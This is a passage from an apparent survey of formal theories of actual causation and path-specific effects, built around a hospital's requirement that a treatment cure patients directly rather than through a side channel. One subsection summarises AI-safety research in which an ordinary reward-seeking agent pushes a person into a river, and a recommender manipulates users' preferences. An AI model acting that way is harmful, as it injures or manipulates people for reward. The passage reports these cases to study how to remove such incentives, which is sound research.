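Halpern regards this as a feature, since including a variable for the mechanism suggests that the modeller cares about it. That is reasonable when explaining a forest fire, but less so in a specification, because whoever writes the model could then choose the verdict. A natural restriction is to allow an extra variable only if it stands for something one could hold fixed in the patient. In the backup system, holding *h*ₛ at 0 means stopping the second compound from acting, perhaps with a drug that blocks it. In the either-way system, nothing in the patient corresponds to holding *n* at 0 while *s* = 1 and *t* = 0.

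### From variables to temporal properties

All these definitions concern a finite set of variables. One could apply them to a run by using one variable per input and step, but on an infinite run the analysis might then return infinitely many events as causes. Coenen and colleagues instead treat the cause *C* as a property of the whole input sequence and the effect *E* as a property of the outputs. Their definition, which they use to prove that no trace property captures causation, has the same outline as Halpern's. It requires that *C* and *E* hold on the actual run, that the closest runs without *C* can avoid *E*, and that no stricter condition than *C* meets the first two requirements. To apply it, one must know which runs are closest, which outputs one may reset, and how to check minimality against infinitely many alternatives.

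The arbiter from earlier, with two users, illustrates each of these. Write req₀ and req₁ for the users' requests and grant₀ and grant₁ for the replies. The spurious arbiter, which ignores requests, can produce the run

{req₁, grant₁} {req₀, grant₀} {req₁, grant₁} {req₀, grant₀} …

To test whether "eventually req₁" caused "eventually grant₁", we delete every req₁ and leave req₀ alone. The arbiter then produces {grant₁} {req₀, grant₀} and so on, so the request was not the cause. An arbiter that works properly can produce

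{req₁} {req₀, grant₁} {req₁, grant₀} {req₀, grant₁} …

Deleting every req₁ from this trace gives { } {req₀} {grant₀} {req₀} {grant₀} and so on. User 1 then never gets a grant, so the request was the cause.

Deleting req₁ while keeping req₀ gives a closest run. Coenen and colleagues count one run as closer to the actual run than another if its input changes are a strict subset of the other's. When runs are infinite, a closest run may not exist. Suppose user 1 requests access at every step, and the candidate cause is "req₁ occurs infinitely often". To make that false, the requests have to stop at some point. But a run in which they stop one step later is always closer, so the test would pass because there is no closest run to check.

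Their solution is to compare two runs only if they make *C* false in the same way, which here means the requests stop at the same step. Every stopping point then has its own closest run. The comparison still excludes needless changes, since a run that also deletes req₀ is further away than one that doesn't. Finkbeiner and colleagues later removed the need for closest runs. They require that for every run without *C* there is another, at least as close to the actual run, on which the effect fails. This permits simpler orderings and is the basis of their algorithm for computing causes.

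### Resetting outputs

The arbiter has its own version of the backup system. Suppose that user 1 makes two requests in a row and gets one grant:

{req₁} {req₁, grant₁} { } { } …

The first request led to the grant, and the arbiter ignored the second. But if we delete the first request, the second takes effect and the run becomes { } {req₁} {grant₁} { } …. User 1 still eventually gets a grant, so the but-for test fails, just as it does for Suzy. We can fix this with a contingency that resets the arbiter's output at the third step of the new run to what it actually was, which is nothing. The result is { } {req₁} { } { } …, with no grant, so the first request was the cause. We would not need the contingency if the effect were more precise, such as a grant at the second step. The first request is a but-for cause of that effect, because without it the grant comes one step later.

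After an output is reset to its actual value, the system's later behaviour has to follow from the reset. Coenen and colleagues ensure this with a counterfactual automaton, which they build from the system and an actual run made up of a finite beginning and a loop. The automaton contains one copy of the system for each position in the beginning and the loop, and it moves from copy to copy as the run proceeds, so it tracks the actual outputs at each position. Each output also has a switch. When the switch is on, the output takes its actual value, and the automaton jumps to a state with the resulting outputs. With all the switches off, the automaton behaves like the original system.

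Several states may show the same outputs, in which case the automaton can jump to any of them. The precision of the analysis therefore depends on how much of the state the outputs show. In the cure example, if *r* is the only output of the backup system, a reset can only make the patient well, so the analysis can't distinguish the backup system from the either-way system. If we also make *h*ₜ and *h*ₛ outputs and give them a step of their own before *r*, the actual run is {*t*, *s*} {*h*ₜ} {*r*} {*r*} …, and without *t* it would have been {*s*} {*h*ₛ} {*r*} {*r*} …. Resetting *h*ₛ gives {*s*} { } { } { } …, where the patient stays ill, so the treatment was the cause.

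For the either-way system, the temporal definition gives "*t* or *s*" where Halpern's 2015 definition gives "*t* and *s*". Both answers express the same dependence. Halpern tests a pair by changing both members at once. Coenen and colleagues test a condition by making it false with as few changes as possible. Removing one compound is enough to make "*t* and *s*" false, but the patient still recovers. Making "*t* or *s*" false requires removing both compounds, which prevents recovery.

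### Checking a temporal cause

Coenen and colleagues prove that one can check minimality by looking at individual runs, without comparing *C* to the infinitely many stricter conditions that could compete with it. If *C* passes the first two tests, it is minimal exactly when every run that satisfies *C* has the effect, whatever outputs one resets, and no closest run without *C* is closer to the actual run than some run with *C*. If a run violated either requirement, removing that run from *C* would leave a stricter cause.

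The whole definition then becomes one HyperQPTL formula, which a model checker evaluates on the counterfactual automaton. The formula combines these requirements:

- The actual run satisfies *C* and *E*.
- For each closest run without *C*, the automaton has a run with the same inputs on which *E* is false.
- Every run of the automaton that satisfies *C* also satisfies *E*.
- No closest run without *C* is closer to the actual run than a run with *C*.

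Like the but-for formula, it needs only one switch from universal to existential quantifiers. (The accepted manuscript quantifies universally over the runs that might be closer, which would test every run without *C*, not just the closest ones. An existential quantifier there fits the definition and keeps the number of switches the same.) Since HyperQPTL model checking is decidable, it is also decidable whether one ω-regular property caused another on such a run.

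The extra power of HyperQPTL over HyperLTL is sometimes necessary. In one example, a small system ignores its input at every second step, and the cause of the output is that the input eventually occurs at an odd-numbered step. LTL can't express this cause.

### Same equations, different verdicts

A Halpern–Pearl verdict depends only on the equations and the background factors. Hall (2007) objects in *Structural Equations and Causation* that the definition leaves out the difference between a system's default state and a deviation from it.

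This problem could easily arise in a hospital. Suppose a patient who was never ill gets the treatment anyway and is well the next day. Write *v* for "the patient never caught the illness". Then *r* = *t* ∨ *v*, with *t* and *v* both equal to 1, which is the either-way system with *v* in place of *s*. Any definition that uses only the equations must therefore give *t* the same status in both cases. *t* is a cause under the 2005 definition and part of a cause under the 2015 definition, although the treatment cured nobody. In the usual version of the example, a bodyguard puts an antidote into coffee that an assassin decided not to poison.

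Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, respond by adding an ordering of possible worlds, from more to less normal. A world here is any assignment of values to the model's variables, even one that breaks the equations. To show that something is a cause, one must identify what they call a witness, a world in which the cause and the effect are both absent. Their extra clause requires the witness to be at least as normal as the actual world.

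In the coffee story, the witness is a world with poison, no antidote and a dead victim. Poisoning coffee and putting antidote in it are both abnormal, so Halpern and Hitchcock treat the witness and the actual world as incomparable, and the antidote is not a cause. Halpern's 2008 paper had ranked all worlds on a single scale, which would force a comparison. In the either-way system, if giving either compound is abnormal, the witness in which the patient gets neither is more normal than the actual world, so *t* remains a cause under the 2005 definition. The two cases now get different verdicts even though they have the same equations.

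Experiments suggest that people reason in this way. In a story by Knobe and Fraser, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, though only assistants are allowed to. The receptionist later has no pen left to take a message. The two acts have identical roles in the equations, but people agreed that the professor caused the problem (2.2 on a scale from −3 to +3) and disagreed that the assistant did (−1.2).

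On Halpern and Hitchcock's account, whether a drug cured somebody depends partly on what people consider normal. They argue that the equations are the objective part, and that actual causation is a more specialised notion people use to assign responsibility after the fact. One can defend or criticise a choice of defaults on rational grounds, as a lawyer would have to. The hospital needs to be careful about what it calls normal. Treating sick patients is standard practice. If *t* = 1 is therefore the normal value, the witness in the drug system, an untreated patient who stays ill, is less normal than what happened, and the treatment no longer counts as a cause of the cure. The hospital would do better to take the untreated course of the illness as the default. Whichever default it chooses, it has to include the normality ordering in its goal.

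Normality also matters in cases with the same structure as the backup system. Two bodyguards want to look as if they had foiled a poisoning. One puts antidote in a drink, and the other adds poison only after the antidote is in. If we hold the poison at its actual value and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote is a cause of survival under all versions of the definition. Most people disagree, since without the antidote there would have been no poison. Halpern replies that the witness, in which the second guard poisons a drink with no antidote in it, contradicts the story and is therefore too abnormal to count.

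That standard also poses a problem for the backup system. Under the 2015 definition, the only witness for *t* is a world where the patient had *s*, had no treatment, and *s* didn't act. That world contradicts the equation for *h*ₛ just as badly. The 2005 definition allows a better witness, in which the patient gets neither compound and every equation for *h*ₜ, *h*ₛ and *r* holds. Anyone who combines normality with the 2015 definition therefore needs a further reason to accept one witness and reject the other.

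Another option is to improve the model instead of appealing to normality. For the never-ill patient, the improved model has a variable for "the treatment clears the illness", equal to *t* ∧ ¬*v*, and *r* is true if this variable or *v* is true. The new variable is 0 because there was no illness to clear, and *t* is no longer even part of a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock mention the same fix for the coffee story, with a variable for "the antidote neutralises poison", and call it arguably preferable. *Essential Structure for Causal Models* (2025) also looks for the solution in the model, and defends a principle for when a model is suitable for judging actual causation. Improving the model seems better for a specification, since an engineer can investigate whether a treatment cleared an illness more easily than whether a world is normal.

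Halpern also rejects the H-account, a variant of the Halpern–Pearl definition that Hall considered, which requires the variables on the route from cause to effect to keep their actual values under the contingency. In the counterexample, two people vote for a measure that needs one vote, and a machine counts the votes. To show that the first vote mattered, we have to remove the second, which changes the count from 2 to 1. The H-account forbids that change, so under it neither vote is a cause. Adding a counter to the either-way system shouldn't stop the votes from being causes. Hall then proposed his own theory, and Hitchcock (2009) gave counterexamples to it in *Structural Equations and Causation*.

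### Definitions fitted to examples

In *Counterfactual Causality from First Principles?*, Gössler, Sokolsky and Stefani (2017) object to this exchange of definitions and counterexamples. They complain that researchers test definitions of causation against intuitions about a few simple stories, then patch the definitions when a new story comes along, a practice they call TEGAR ("textbook example guided analysis refinement"). They would prefer researchers to first state the formal requirements that any definition should meet.

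The history of the Halpern–Pearl definitions gives the charge some support. The 2001 version failed on a story in which A loads B's gun, B doesn't fire, and C shoots a prisoner dead with another gun. It counted A's loading the gun as a cause of death, because one could consider the contingency where B fires and C doesn't. The 2005 version fixed this but had trouble with elections. Under that version, if a candidate wins by 17 votes to 2, the two opposing voters aren't causes of the victory, but they become causes if a third candidate stands and gets no votes. Under the 2015 version, they aren't causes in either election. Halpern concedes that he knows no convincing way to argue that a definition is the right one, and aims only to show that his is useful.

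Still, the 2015 definition is simpler than both of its predecessors and easier to compute. It would probably have become more complicated if the revisions had merely accommodated one exception after another.

Gössler and colleagues have a more specific complaint. They argue that logically equivalent descriptions should have the same causes, and they use a lamp to show that this can fail under the 2015 definition. Three switches, A, B and C, can each be at −1, 0 or 1. The lamp is on when at least two switches agree or, equivalently, when some position has no switch in it. Suppose A is at 1 and the other two are at −1. If we write the equation the first way, A's position is not a cause of the lamp being on, since B and C agree whatever A does. To write it the second way, we add a variable for each position that is true if no switch is there. If we then hold the variable for position 1 at its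 actual value, false, and move A to 0, no position counts as empty. The lamp goes off, so A's position is a cause.

Halpern holds that the two descriptions of this lamp give different accounts of how it works, and that it is reasonable to call A a cause under the second. The backup system gives the same outcome as the either-way system for every combination of *t* and *s*. If causes may depend only on how the outcome varies with the inputs, the two systems must have the same causes, and no definition can count the treatment as the only cause in the backup system. A weaker requirement would avoid this result by requiring two models to have the same causes only when they also agree about every intermediate event that one could observe or block. The backup and either-way systems differ on such events, so they may have different causes. Whether the two lamps also differ depends on whether some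 part of the second lamp really detects empty positions.

Gössler and colleagues also want definitions that work for systems that run over time and that keep their meaning as a model becomes more detailed. Their motivating case is a patient who gets an overdose from a pain-medication pump. The pump may have run slightly fast, its safety interlock may have reacted late, or the patient may have been unusually sensitive to the drug. Temporal causality, which came five years later, meets the first requirement, at least for systems with discrete steps, but it doesn't cover continuous quantities such as the flow from the pump.

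### Sufficient reasons

The sufficient reasons of Frenkel and Rutman Moshe, sets of input events that guarantee the effect, offer a simpler alternative. In deterministic systems such as theirs, sufficient reasons depend only on the relation between inputs and outputs, so they satisfy even the strict requirement about equivalent descriptions. But meeting that requirement means losing the distinction between the either-way system and the backup system, because on the shared run both have the same two minimal reasons, {*t*} and {*s*}. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe accept this result for Suzy and Billy. They write that we can use actual causes to decide whom to hold accountable, and sufficient reasons to identify which actions would be enough to get the same outcome again.

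Minimal sets of events don't always exist. Suppose user 1 of an arbiter requests access at every step and the effect is that grants occur infinitely often. Any infinite set of these requests is sufficient, and it remains sufficient after removing any one request. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe therefore also define temporal sufficient reasons, which are conditions on the whole input sequence. They look for the weakest condition that guarantees the effect, and prove that it always exists, is unique, and is ω-regular. They construct it by taking all the system's runs that have the effect and keeping only the inputs.

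| System | Temporal cause on the shared run | Minimal sets of sufficient events | Weakest sufficient condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | *t* | {*t*} | *t* |
| Recovery | no constraint | { } | no constraint |
| Side-channel | *s* | {*s*} | *s* |
| Either-way | *t* ∨ *s* | {*t*}; {*s*} | *t* ∨ *s* |
| Backup (*h*ₜ and *h*ₛ visible) | *t* | {*t*}; {*s*} | *t* ∨ *s* |

Sufficient reasons are easier to check. For one property of the arbiter, the prototype of Frenkel and Rutman Moshe took 0.41 seconds, while CATS, a tool for temporal causes as Coenen and colleagues define them, took 20 seconds. But the two tools check different conditions. In the spurious arbiter, the prototype accepts "eventually req₁" as a sufficient reason for a grant because the grant always comes, while CATS rejects it as a cause. Only the minimal sufficient reason, which places no constraint on the inputs, shows that the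 request was irrelevant.

They also study contrastive explanations, which are the closest runs on which the effect fails. Earlier work on neural networks found that minimal sufficient reasons and minimal contrastive explanations determine each other. In reactive systems they do not, but a minimal contrastive explanation must still change at least one event in every minimal sufficient reason. In the either-way and backup systems, it must therefore remove both compounds.

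The weakest sufficient condition is unsuitable for the hospital's goal because it is the same for every run that has the effect. If a patient in the either-way system got only the treatment, the weakest sufficient condition is still "*t* or *s*", although this patient never had *s*. For the same patient, the minimal set of sufficient events is {*t*}, and the temporal cause is *t*.

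## Conditions on the path from treatment to cure

The second half of the hospital's goal, "not through a side channel", concerns how the treatment worked. In the linked pair, where both compounds come in one kit, *t* is a but-for cause of the cure in both systems. The systems differ only in the causal route, which is direct in the linked drug system (*r* = *t*) and runs through *s* in the linked side-channel system (*r* = *s*).

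Requiring that *s* not be a cause of the cure would separate these two systems, but it would also reject a patient who was already taking the second compound for another reason and needed both it and the treatment to get well. A condition on the path avoids this because it concerns only the treatment's effect through *s*.

### Effects along chosen routes

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl 2013, first published in 2001) shows how to split an effect by causal path. In its example, a drug causes headaches, patients with headaches take aspirin, and the aspirin may also affect the disease. To measure the drug's effect other than through aspirin, we could fix everybody's aspirin at the same dose, which gives the "controlled" direct effect. Or we could keep each patient's aspirin at whatever that patient would have taken without the drug, which gives the "natural" direct effect. The two can differ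 for a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. This patient's natural direct effect is zero, because the aspirin dose stays at zero, but the controlled direct effect at a normal dose of aspirin is not.

Fixing variables cannot isolate the indirect effect, because the direct route has no variable to fix. Pearl's solution is to withhold the drug and give the patient as much aspirin as he or she would have taken if given the drug.

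In the kit example, *s* is 1 with the treatment and 0 without it. Writing *r*(*t*, *s*) for the outcome that the equation gives,

total effect = *r*(1, 1) − *r*(0, 0)

direct effect = *r*(1, 0) − *r*(0, 0)

effect through *s* = *r*(0, 1) − *r*(0, 0)

| Kit | Equation | Total | Direct | Through *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked drug | *r* = *t* | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Linked side-channel | *r* = *s* | 1 | 0 | 1 |
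| Either compound is enough | *r* = *t* ∨ *s* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both are necessary | *r* = *t* ∧ *s* | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the last two rows, the direct and indirect effects do not add up to the total effect, although they would in a linear model. Pearl proves that, in general, the total effect equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, from treatment to no treatment. In the bottom row, the direct effect is 0. Changing only *s* back to its untreated value in a treated patient takes *r* from 1 to 0, so the reverse indirect effect is −1 and the total effect is 0 − (−1) = 1.

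So the hospital can't just require no effect through *s*, because the kit in the bottom row would pass even though its cure depends on the second compound. The hospital should also require a direct effect of 1, so that only the linked drug system passes.

For longer routes, one chooses a set *g* of arrows in the causal diagram. Each variable's equation then uses the current values of the causes that reach it by arrows in *g*. For its other causes it uses the values they would have had without the treatment:

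*f*\*(causes) = *f*(causes in *g*, untreated values of the rest)

The path-specific effect is the total effect of the treatment in this altered model. The method disables causal paths but still lets the variables vary. Pearl's example is a manufacturer who wants to know whether the drug would still work if it no longer caused headaches. Setting "headache" to zero would be the wrong calculation, because people also get headaches for other reasons and take aspirin for those.

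### What trials can measure

The table relied on knowing the equations. From data, the difficulty is that nobody can observe how much of the second compound a treated patient would have taken without treatment. The average direct effect is still computable if no hidden factor influences two of the variables:

direct effect = Σₛ [E(*r* | *t* = 1, *s*) − E(*r* | *t* = 0, *s*)] · P(*s* | *t* = 0)

Suppose patients can now get *s* separately, and that 70% of treated patients take it, against 20% of untreated ones. The recovery rate is 90% with both compounds, 60% with only *t*, 50% with only *s*, and 10% with neither. The direct effect is 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.1) + 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.48. The effect through *s* is (0.7 − 0.2) × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.20, and the total effect is 0.81 − 0.18 = 0.63. The formula can't be applied to existing records of the linked pair, because nobody has had *t* without *s*.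 The results are also averages, so they don't establish what happened in any one patient.

For some routes, no trial can determine the effect. Pearl left open which path-specific effects can be determined from data, and Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) answered the question in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*. Suppose the treatment tends to cause a fever. The fever helps to clear the illness, which the hospital accepts, but nurses also give the second compound to anyone with a fever, which the hospital does not accept. To isolate the permitted effect, the fever must take the value it would have with treatment where it acts on the illness, and the value it would have without treatment where it prompts the nurses. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their story. A permitted route leads from the treatment to this variable, and both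 a permitted and a forbidden route lead from it to the outcome.

Computing the effect requires knowing how often the same patient would have a fever with the treatment and without it, and no experiment reveals that. To prove this, Avin and colleagues construct two models that agree on every experiment. With the labels changed to suit the hospital, there are three equally common types of patient:

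| Type | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | fever only if untreated | fever either way |
| 2 | fever only if treated | fever only if treated |
| 3 | fever only if treated | no fever either way |

In both models, two thirds of patients have a fever if treated and one third do if untreated. Nurses give the second compound, *s*, exactly when a patient has a fever. Everyone who has a fever or receives *s* recovers, and so do half of the rest. Suppose everyone is treated, but the nurses give *s* only to patients who would have had a fever without treatment. In model A everyone recovers, because each patient has a fever either with treatment or without it. In model B, one third of patients (type 3) have no fever in either case, and half of them stay ill, so 5/6 of all patients recover. Without treatment, 2/3 recover in both models, so the permitted effect is 1/3 in model A and 1/6 in model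 B.

Experiments determine the effect if there is no recanting witness and no hidden factor influences two of the variables. Avin and colleagues illustrate the difference with AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics, and patients treat the headaches with painkillers. A trial can isolate AZT's effect on survival through painkillers, because headaches affect survival only through them, but not its effect through antibiotics, because pneumonia also affects survival directly.

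*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) splits the treatment into components that one could in principle give separately, so that a future randomised trial could test claims about the routes from treatment to cure. This avoids combining two conditions in one patient. The results agree with Pearl's except where there is a recanting witness.

### Active routes

Path-specific effects compare the treated patient with an untreated baseline, whereas *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (Hitchcock, 2001) starts from what actually happened. A route from *X* to *Z* is active if changing *X* would have changed *Z* while every variable on the other routes between them kept its actual value. One event caused another if an active route connects them in an appropriate model. This test is close to the contingencies of Halpern and Pearl, but it applies to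 a particular route.

If we hold *s* at its actual value of 1 in the linked drug system and withhold *t*, the patient stays ill, so the direct route is active. In the linked side-channel system, the only route runs through *s*, and it is active.

In the kit where either compound is enough, the test gives the two routes different verdicts even though the compounds have the same effect. If we hold *s* at 1 and withhold *t*, the patient still recovers, so the direct route is inactive. To test the route through *s*, we would need to hold a variable on the direct route fixed, but that route has no intermediate variable. Withholding *t* then removes both compounds and the patient stays ill, so the route through *s* is active. Hitchcock concedes that one can't isolate a route when its rival is direct. He also offers a weaker test, similar to the 2005 Halpern–Pearl definition, which both routes pass.

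### Training an agent to ignore a route

An engineer may want an agent that has no reason to use the forbidden route. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call parts of the world delicate when it is hard to say what we want for them and deliberate influence on them can easily do harm. A user's political beliefs are an example. An agent rewarded for clicks may learn to make its users more predictable, and it is hard to prevent this with a better reward because someone would have to specify which beliefs users ought to have.

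Their method relies on an earlier result by Everitt and others. A causal diagram allows an agent to have an incentive to control some variable exactly when a directed path runs from the agent's action through that variable to its reward. So Farquhar and colleagues cut the path during training:

1. Choose a default action or policy.
2. Predict how the delicate part of the world would develop under it.
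3. Score each candidate action by the reward it would earn if the delicate part developed in that way, whatever the agent did, and everything else responded normally.

The prediction in step 2 can come from simulating a trustworthy policy, from a rule about how the delicate part usually changes, or from holding that part at its current value. Over several time steps, the rest of the environment is usually a recanting witness because it affects the reward both directly and through the delicate part. The exact score can therefore be computed only in a simulator or under extra assumptions.

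In a small test, an agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and gets 10. The path-specific agent scores every plan as if the person were still on the path, so it gives the short way no value and takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues consider this desirable, since the agent still responds to the world without using the person as a means.

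Another experiment simulates a recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users grow more interested in whatever they see. All three ways of predicting users' preferences reduced preference drift, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. Preferences still drifted, because even random recommendations changed them a little. Accurate recommendations changed them faster because they repeatedly showed people the same topics. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if its unintended side effects are harmless, which is hard to prove.

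The same limit applies to the hospital. An agent trained this way, with "no treatment" as the default, would score a kit by *r*(1, 0). It would have a reason to use the linked drug kit but not the linked side-channel kit. It would also use the kit in which either compound is enough, even though the second compound in that kit does as much as the treatment. The method controls which effects count in favour of an action, but the cure may still come about through another path.

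*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) later connected this to intention by proving that, under its definition, an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if a directed path leads from its decision through that outcome to its utility. Removing every such path therefore rules out the intention as well as the incentive. The paper cites path-specific objectives as a use for such results.

### The right cause in the wrong way

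Philosophers of action have worked on a similar problem since the 1960s. According to causal theories of action, a person does something intentionally if the right beliefs and desires cause it. Donald Davidson, who held such a theory, described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on the rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that he loosens his grip. His desire caused what he desired, yet he didn't let go intentionally. Davidson concluded that the causal chain "must follow the right sort of route" and thought it hopeless to specify which sort that was.

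Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, defends this pessimism and collects other cases. In one, from Ralf Stoecker, a man injects himself with a substance to cure his nausea. The substance is useless, but he injects it so clumsily that the pain makes him vomit, which settles his stomach. The injection is a but-for cause of the cure, and no second compound is involved.

One proposal is to compare the causal chain with the person's plan. The man planned for the substance to work, and it didn't. Keil objects that every course of events departs from the plan a little, and that plans leave most details open, so the chain often has nothing specific to depart from. Another proposal adds that the cause must work "in the normal way" and leaves scientists to determine what that is. Keil replies that the distinction between normal and deviant chains doesn't exist in nature. He compares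 deviant chains to the side effects of medicines, which differ from the main effects only in that nobody wants them.

McDonnell's *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains* proposes a general criterion borrowed from Stephen Yablo, who holds that a cause should be no more specific than the effect requires. If a pigeon pecks at anything red and we show it a scarlet triangle, it pecks because the triangle is red, not because it is scarlet. Any thought of harming someone would have unnerved the climber, so a thought about ropes is too specific to count as the cause. The same reasoning applies to the needle case, since any similar pain would have made the man vomit, whatever was in the syringe.

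This criterion would reject too much if it were a clause in the hospital's goal. McDonnell himself notes that hemlock killed Socrates, although other poisons would also have killed him. If any of five antibiotics would have cured a patient, giving this particular one is also "too specific". The hospital could instead describe the treatment as "an antibiotic", but then the verdict depends on how it words the cause.

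Others doubt that a criterion is necessary. Tännsjö (2009), in *On deviant causal chains*, argues that causal theories can do without a general one. Di Nucci, in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, would stop trying to repair these theories and start from control instead, arguing that the climber had lost control of his grip. A hospital can apply part of this idea by asking whether the doctor was monitoring the treatment and could have corrected it. That is a sensible rule of practice, but a closely monitored patient can still recover by a route other than the intended one.

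### Dividing a route more finely

Listing the routes is more practical. Any given model has a finite list of routes, and the calculations above can test each one, but another modeller can always divide a route further.

If the model of the nausea case contains only *t* and *r*, the injection has a direct effect on recovery, and a list that permits the direct route accepts the cure. Adding *q* for "the substance acts on the stomach" and *p* for "the needle hurts" shows that the whole effect runs through *p*. A list of forbidden routes would probably have missed this, because nobody thinks of banning pain from a needle. A list that permits only the route through *q* correctly rejects the cure, but one can divide that route too, since the substance might act on the stomach by calming it or by poisoning it so badly that the man vomits.

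Modeling the path from treatment to outcome as a single step can also hide effects that cancel. Pearl mentions a birth-control pill suspected of causing blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself causes clots. A model that leaves out pregnancy has a single arrow from the pill to clots, and it would show no effect if the two effects were equal in size.

Extra variables can mislead too. In an example that Hitchcock discusses, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder didn't save the hiker's life, and a model with variables only for the fall, the ducking and the survival agrees, because no route from the fall to the survival is active. The result changes if we add a variable for whether the boulder is one metre from the hiker's head, when it is too late to start ducking. If we hold that variable at its actual value and suppose that the boulder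 never fell, the hiker has no warning, doesn't duck and dies. The route through ducking is now active, so the model wrongly counts the boulder's fall as a cause of survival.

Hitchcock rejects the larger model because using it means taking seriously the possibility that a boulder appears from nowhere beside somebody's head. He sets three requirements for an appropriate model. It must imply no false counterfactuals, not treat one event as the cause of another that isn't distinct from it, and leave out possibilities too remote to consider. He calls the last requirement pragmatic. It depends on what people are willing to take seriously, so two careful modellers could disagree about it without either being wrong about the world.

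Any list of routes is therefore relative to a model. That is good enough if the hospital can keep dividing the routes until the remaining differences don't matter to it. The needle case shows that *t* → *r* is too coarse. "The substance acts on the stomach" is detailed enough if the hospital doesn't care how it acts.

### What made the treatment work

Sometimes the suspicious part of a case isn't on the route at all. Soloviev and Halpern (2021), in *Security Properties as Nested Causal Statements*, describe an official who has the authority to release government secrets. UFO enthusiasts bribe him, and he tells the press that the government has been in contact with aliens. He may release secrets, and people may give away their money. What went wrong, they argue, is that the bribe caused the secret to be a cause of the press report. They write this as

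bribe ⇝ (secret ⇝ report)

where ⇝ means "is an actual cause of". They use Halpern's 2015 definition and allow the effect to be a causal statement itself.

Such nested statements can distinguish systems that simple ones can't. For example, suppose two lamps each have two switches, all of them on. The first lamp is on when both its switches are on, and the second when its switches are in the same position. Turning off one switch turns off the lamp in either case, and Soloviev and Halpern prove that the two lamps satisfy the same simple causal statements (leaving aside circular ones, in which cause and effect share a variable). But switch 1 being on is a cause of switch 2 having an effect only for the first lamp, which stays off whatever switch 2 does once switch 1 is off. The second lamp still responds to switch 2 when switch 1 is off.

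The inner statement has to be "switch 2 is a cause of the lamp's state, whatever that state is", because "switch 2 is a cause of the lamp being on" would become false for both lamps as soon as switch 1 went off. The paper should be more careful about what the outer test holds fixed. The test must not hold fixed the lamp, or anything between the inner cause and the lamp, since that would cut the connection between them in either system.

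With that restriction, a nested causal statement distinguishes the two linked systems. Let *k* again be the switch that removes the second compound from the kit, and suppose nobody used it (*k* = 0). In the linked side-channel system, using it would have left the patient ill with or without *t*, so *k* = 0 is a cause of the treatment's being a cause of the cure. In the linked drug system, the treatment works whatever *k* is, so *k* = 0 is not a cause of the treatment's being a cause of the cure.

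Nested causal conditions can also express when an effect is acceptable. Alice is repairing her boss Bob's computer and changes the desktop background to her favourite colour. If she would have left the choice to him had he objected, Soloviev and Halpern say that he implicitly authorised the change, because his silence was a cause of her taste being a cause of the colour. If she would have responded to an objection by picking the opposite colour out of spite, her taste would have determined the colour either way, so he did not authorise the change. Further nesting can express delegation, as when Bob lets his secretary decide whether Alice may go ahead.

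### Which routes are legitimate

The cases of the bribed official and the obedient Alice have the same equations once one relabels the values. In both, one variable decides whether another has any influence on the outcome. Yet the nested statement counts against the official and in Alice's favour, because the policy designates Bob, but not the UFO enthusiasts, as trusted to make this decision. Soloviev and Halpern say that the security policy has to specify which variables are trusted, untrusted, secret and public. In a hospital, *r* = *t* ∧ *b* could describe a drug that reaches patients only if a pharmacist approves it, or only if somebody bribes a supplier, and nobody could tell which from the equation alone.

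Which routes to a cure are acceptable also depends on people's purposes. If the man with nausea had taken a drug meant to induce vomiting, vomiting would have been the proper route to his cure. Some patients recover because being treated reassures them. Researchers testing a drug want to exclude that route, while a family doctor may welcome it. Pearl discusses job discrimination cases, in which the court asks whether the employer would have acted the same way had the applicant been of a different sex "and everything else had been the same". Sex may affect hiring directly or through qualifications. A causal model can estimate both effects, but lawmakers and judges decided that only the direct one is illegal, and people still argue about whether that is the right distinction.

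Farquhar and colleagues likewise leave open what counts as delicate, and call the choice a complicated ethical decision. A better model can inform that decision, for instance by showing that a treatment cured the patient by causing pain, or that a harmless-looking arrow combines two large effects that cancel out. But each new variable also raises a question the hospital hasn't answered yet. The hospital's specification therefore needs two parts, possibly written by different people: a causal model, which engineers and doctors can test, and a list of permitted routes and trusted decisions, which somebody has to revise whenever the model changes.

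## Temporal logics with counterfactual operators

A computer can check the hospital's condition only if somebody writes it in a formal language. HyperLTL can express the but-for test, but the formula has to specify what stays the same between the actual run and its counterpart. Some newer logics have an operator for "if this had been different, that would have followed". They determine what stays the same from a separate input, either a similarity relation or a causal model.

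### Closest runs

In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis proposed that we judge a counterfactual by looking at the possible worlds most similar to ours. "If the doctor had withheld the treatment, the patient would have stayed ill" is true if the patient stays ill in the closest worlds without the treatment. Finkbeiner and Siber treat runs as worlds and add Lewis's operators to QPTL, an extension of LTL that can express every ω-regular property. Evaluating one of their formulas requires three things:

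- the actual run
- a universe, which is the set of runs that count as possible, such as all the runs of a system
- a similarity relation, which determines when one run is at least as close to the actual run as another

A typical similarity relation compares changes to the inputs. One run is at least as close as another if every change it makes is also a change the other makes. With φ □→ ψ for "if φ had been true, ψ would have been true", the but-for condition is

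*t* ∧ F *r* ∧ (¬*t* □→ G¬*r*)

The drug, recovery and side-channel systems share a run. In each system, the closest run to it without *t* keeps *s*. The patient stays ill on that closest run in the drug system but recovers in the other two, so the formula is true only in the drug system. The formula is about one run, but its truth also depends on the universe, which differs between the systems.

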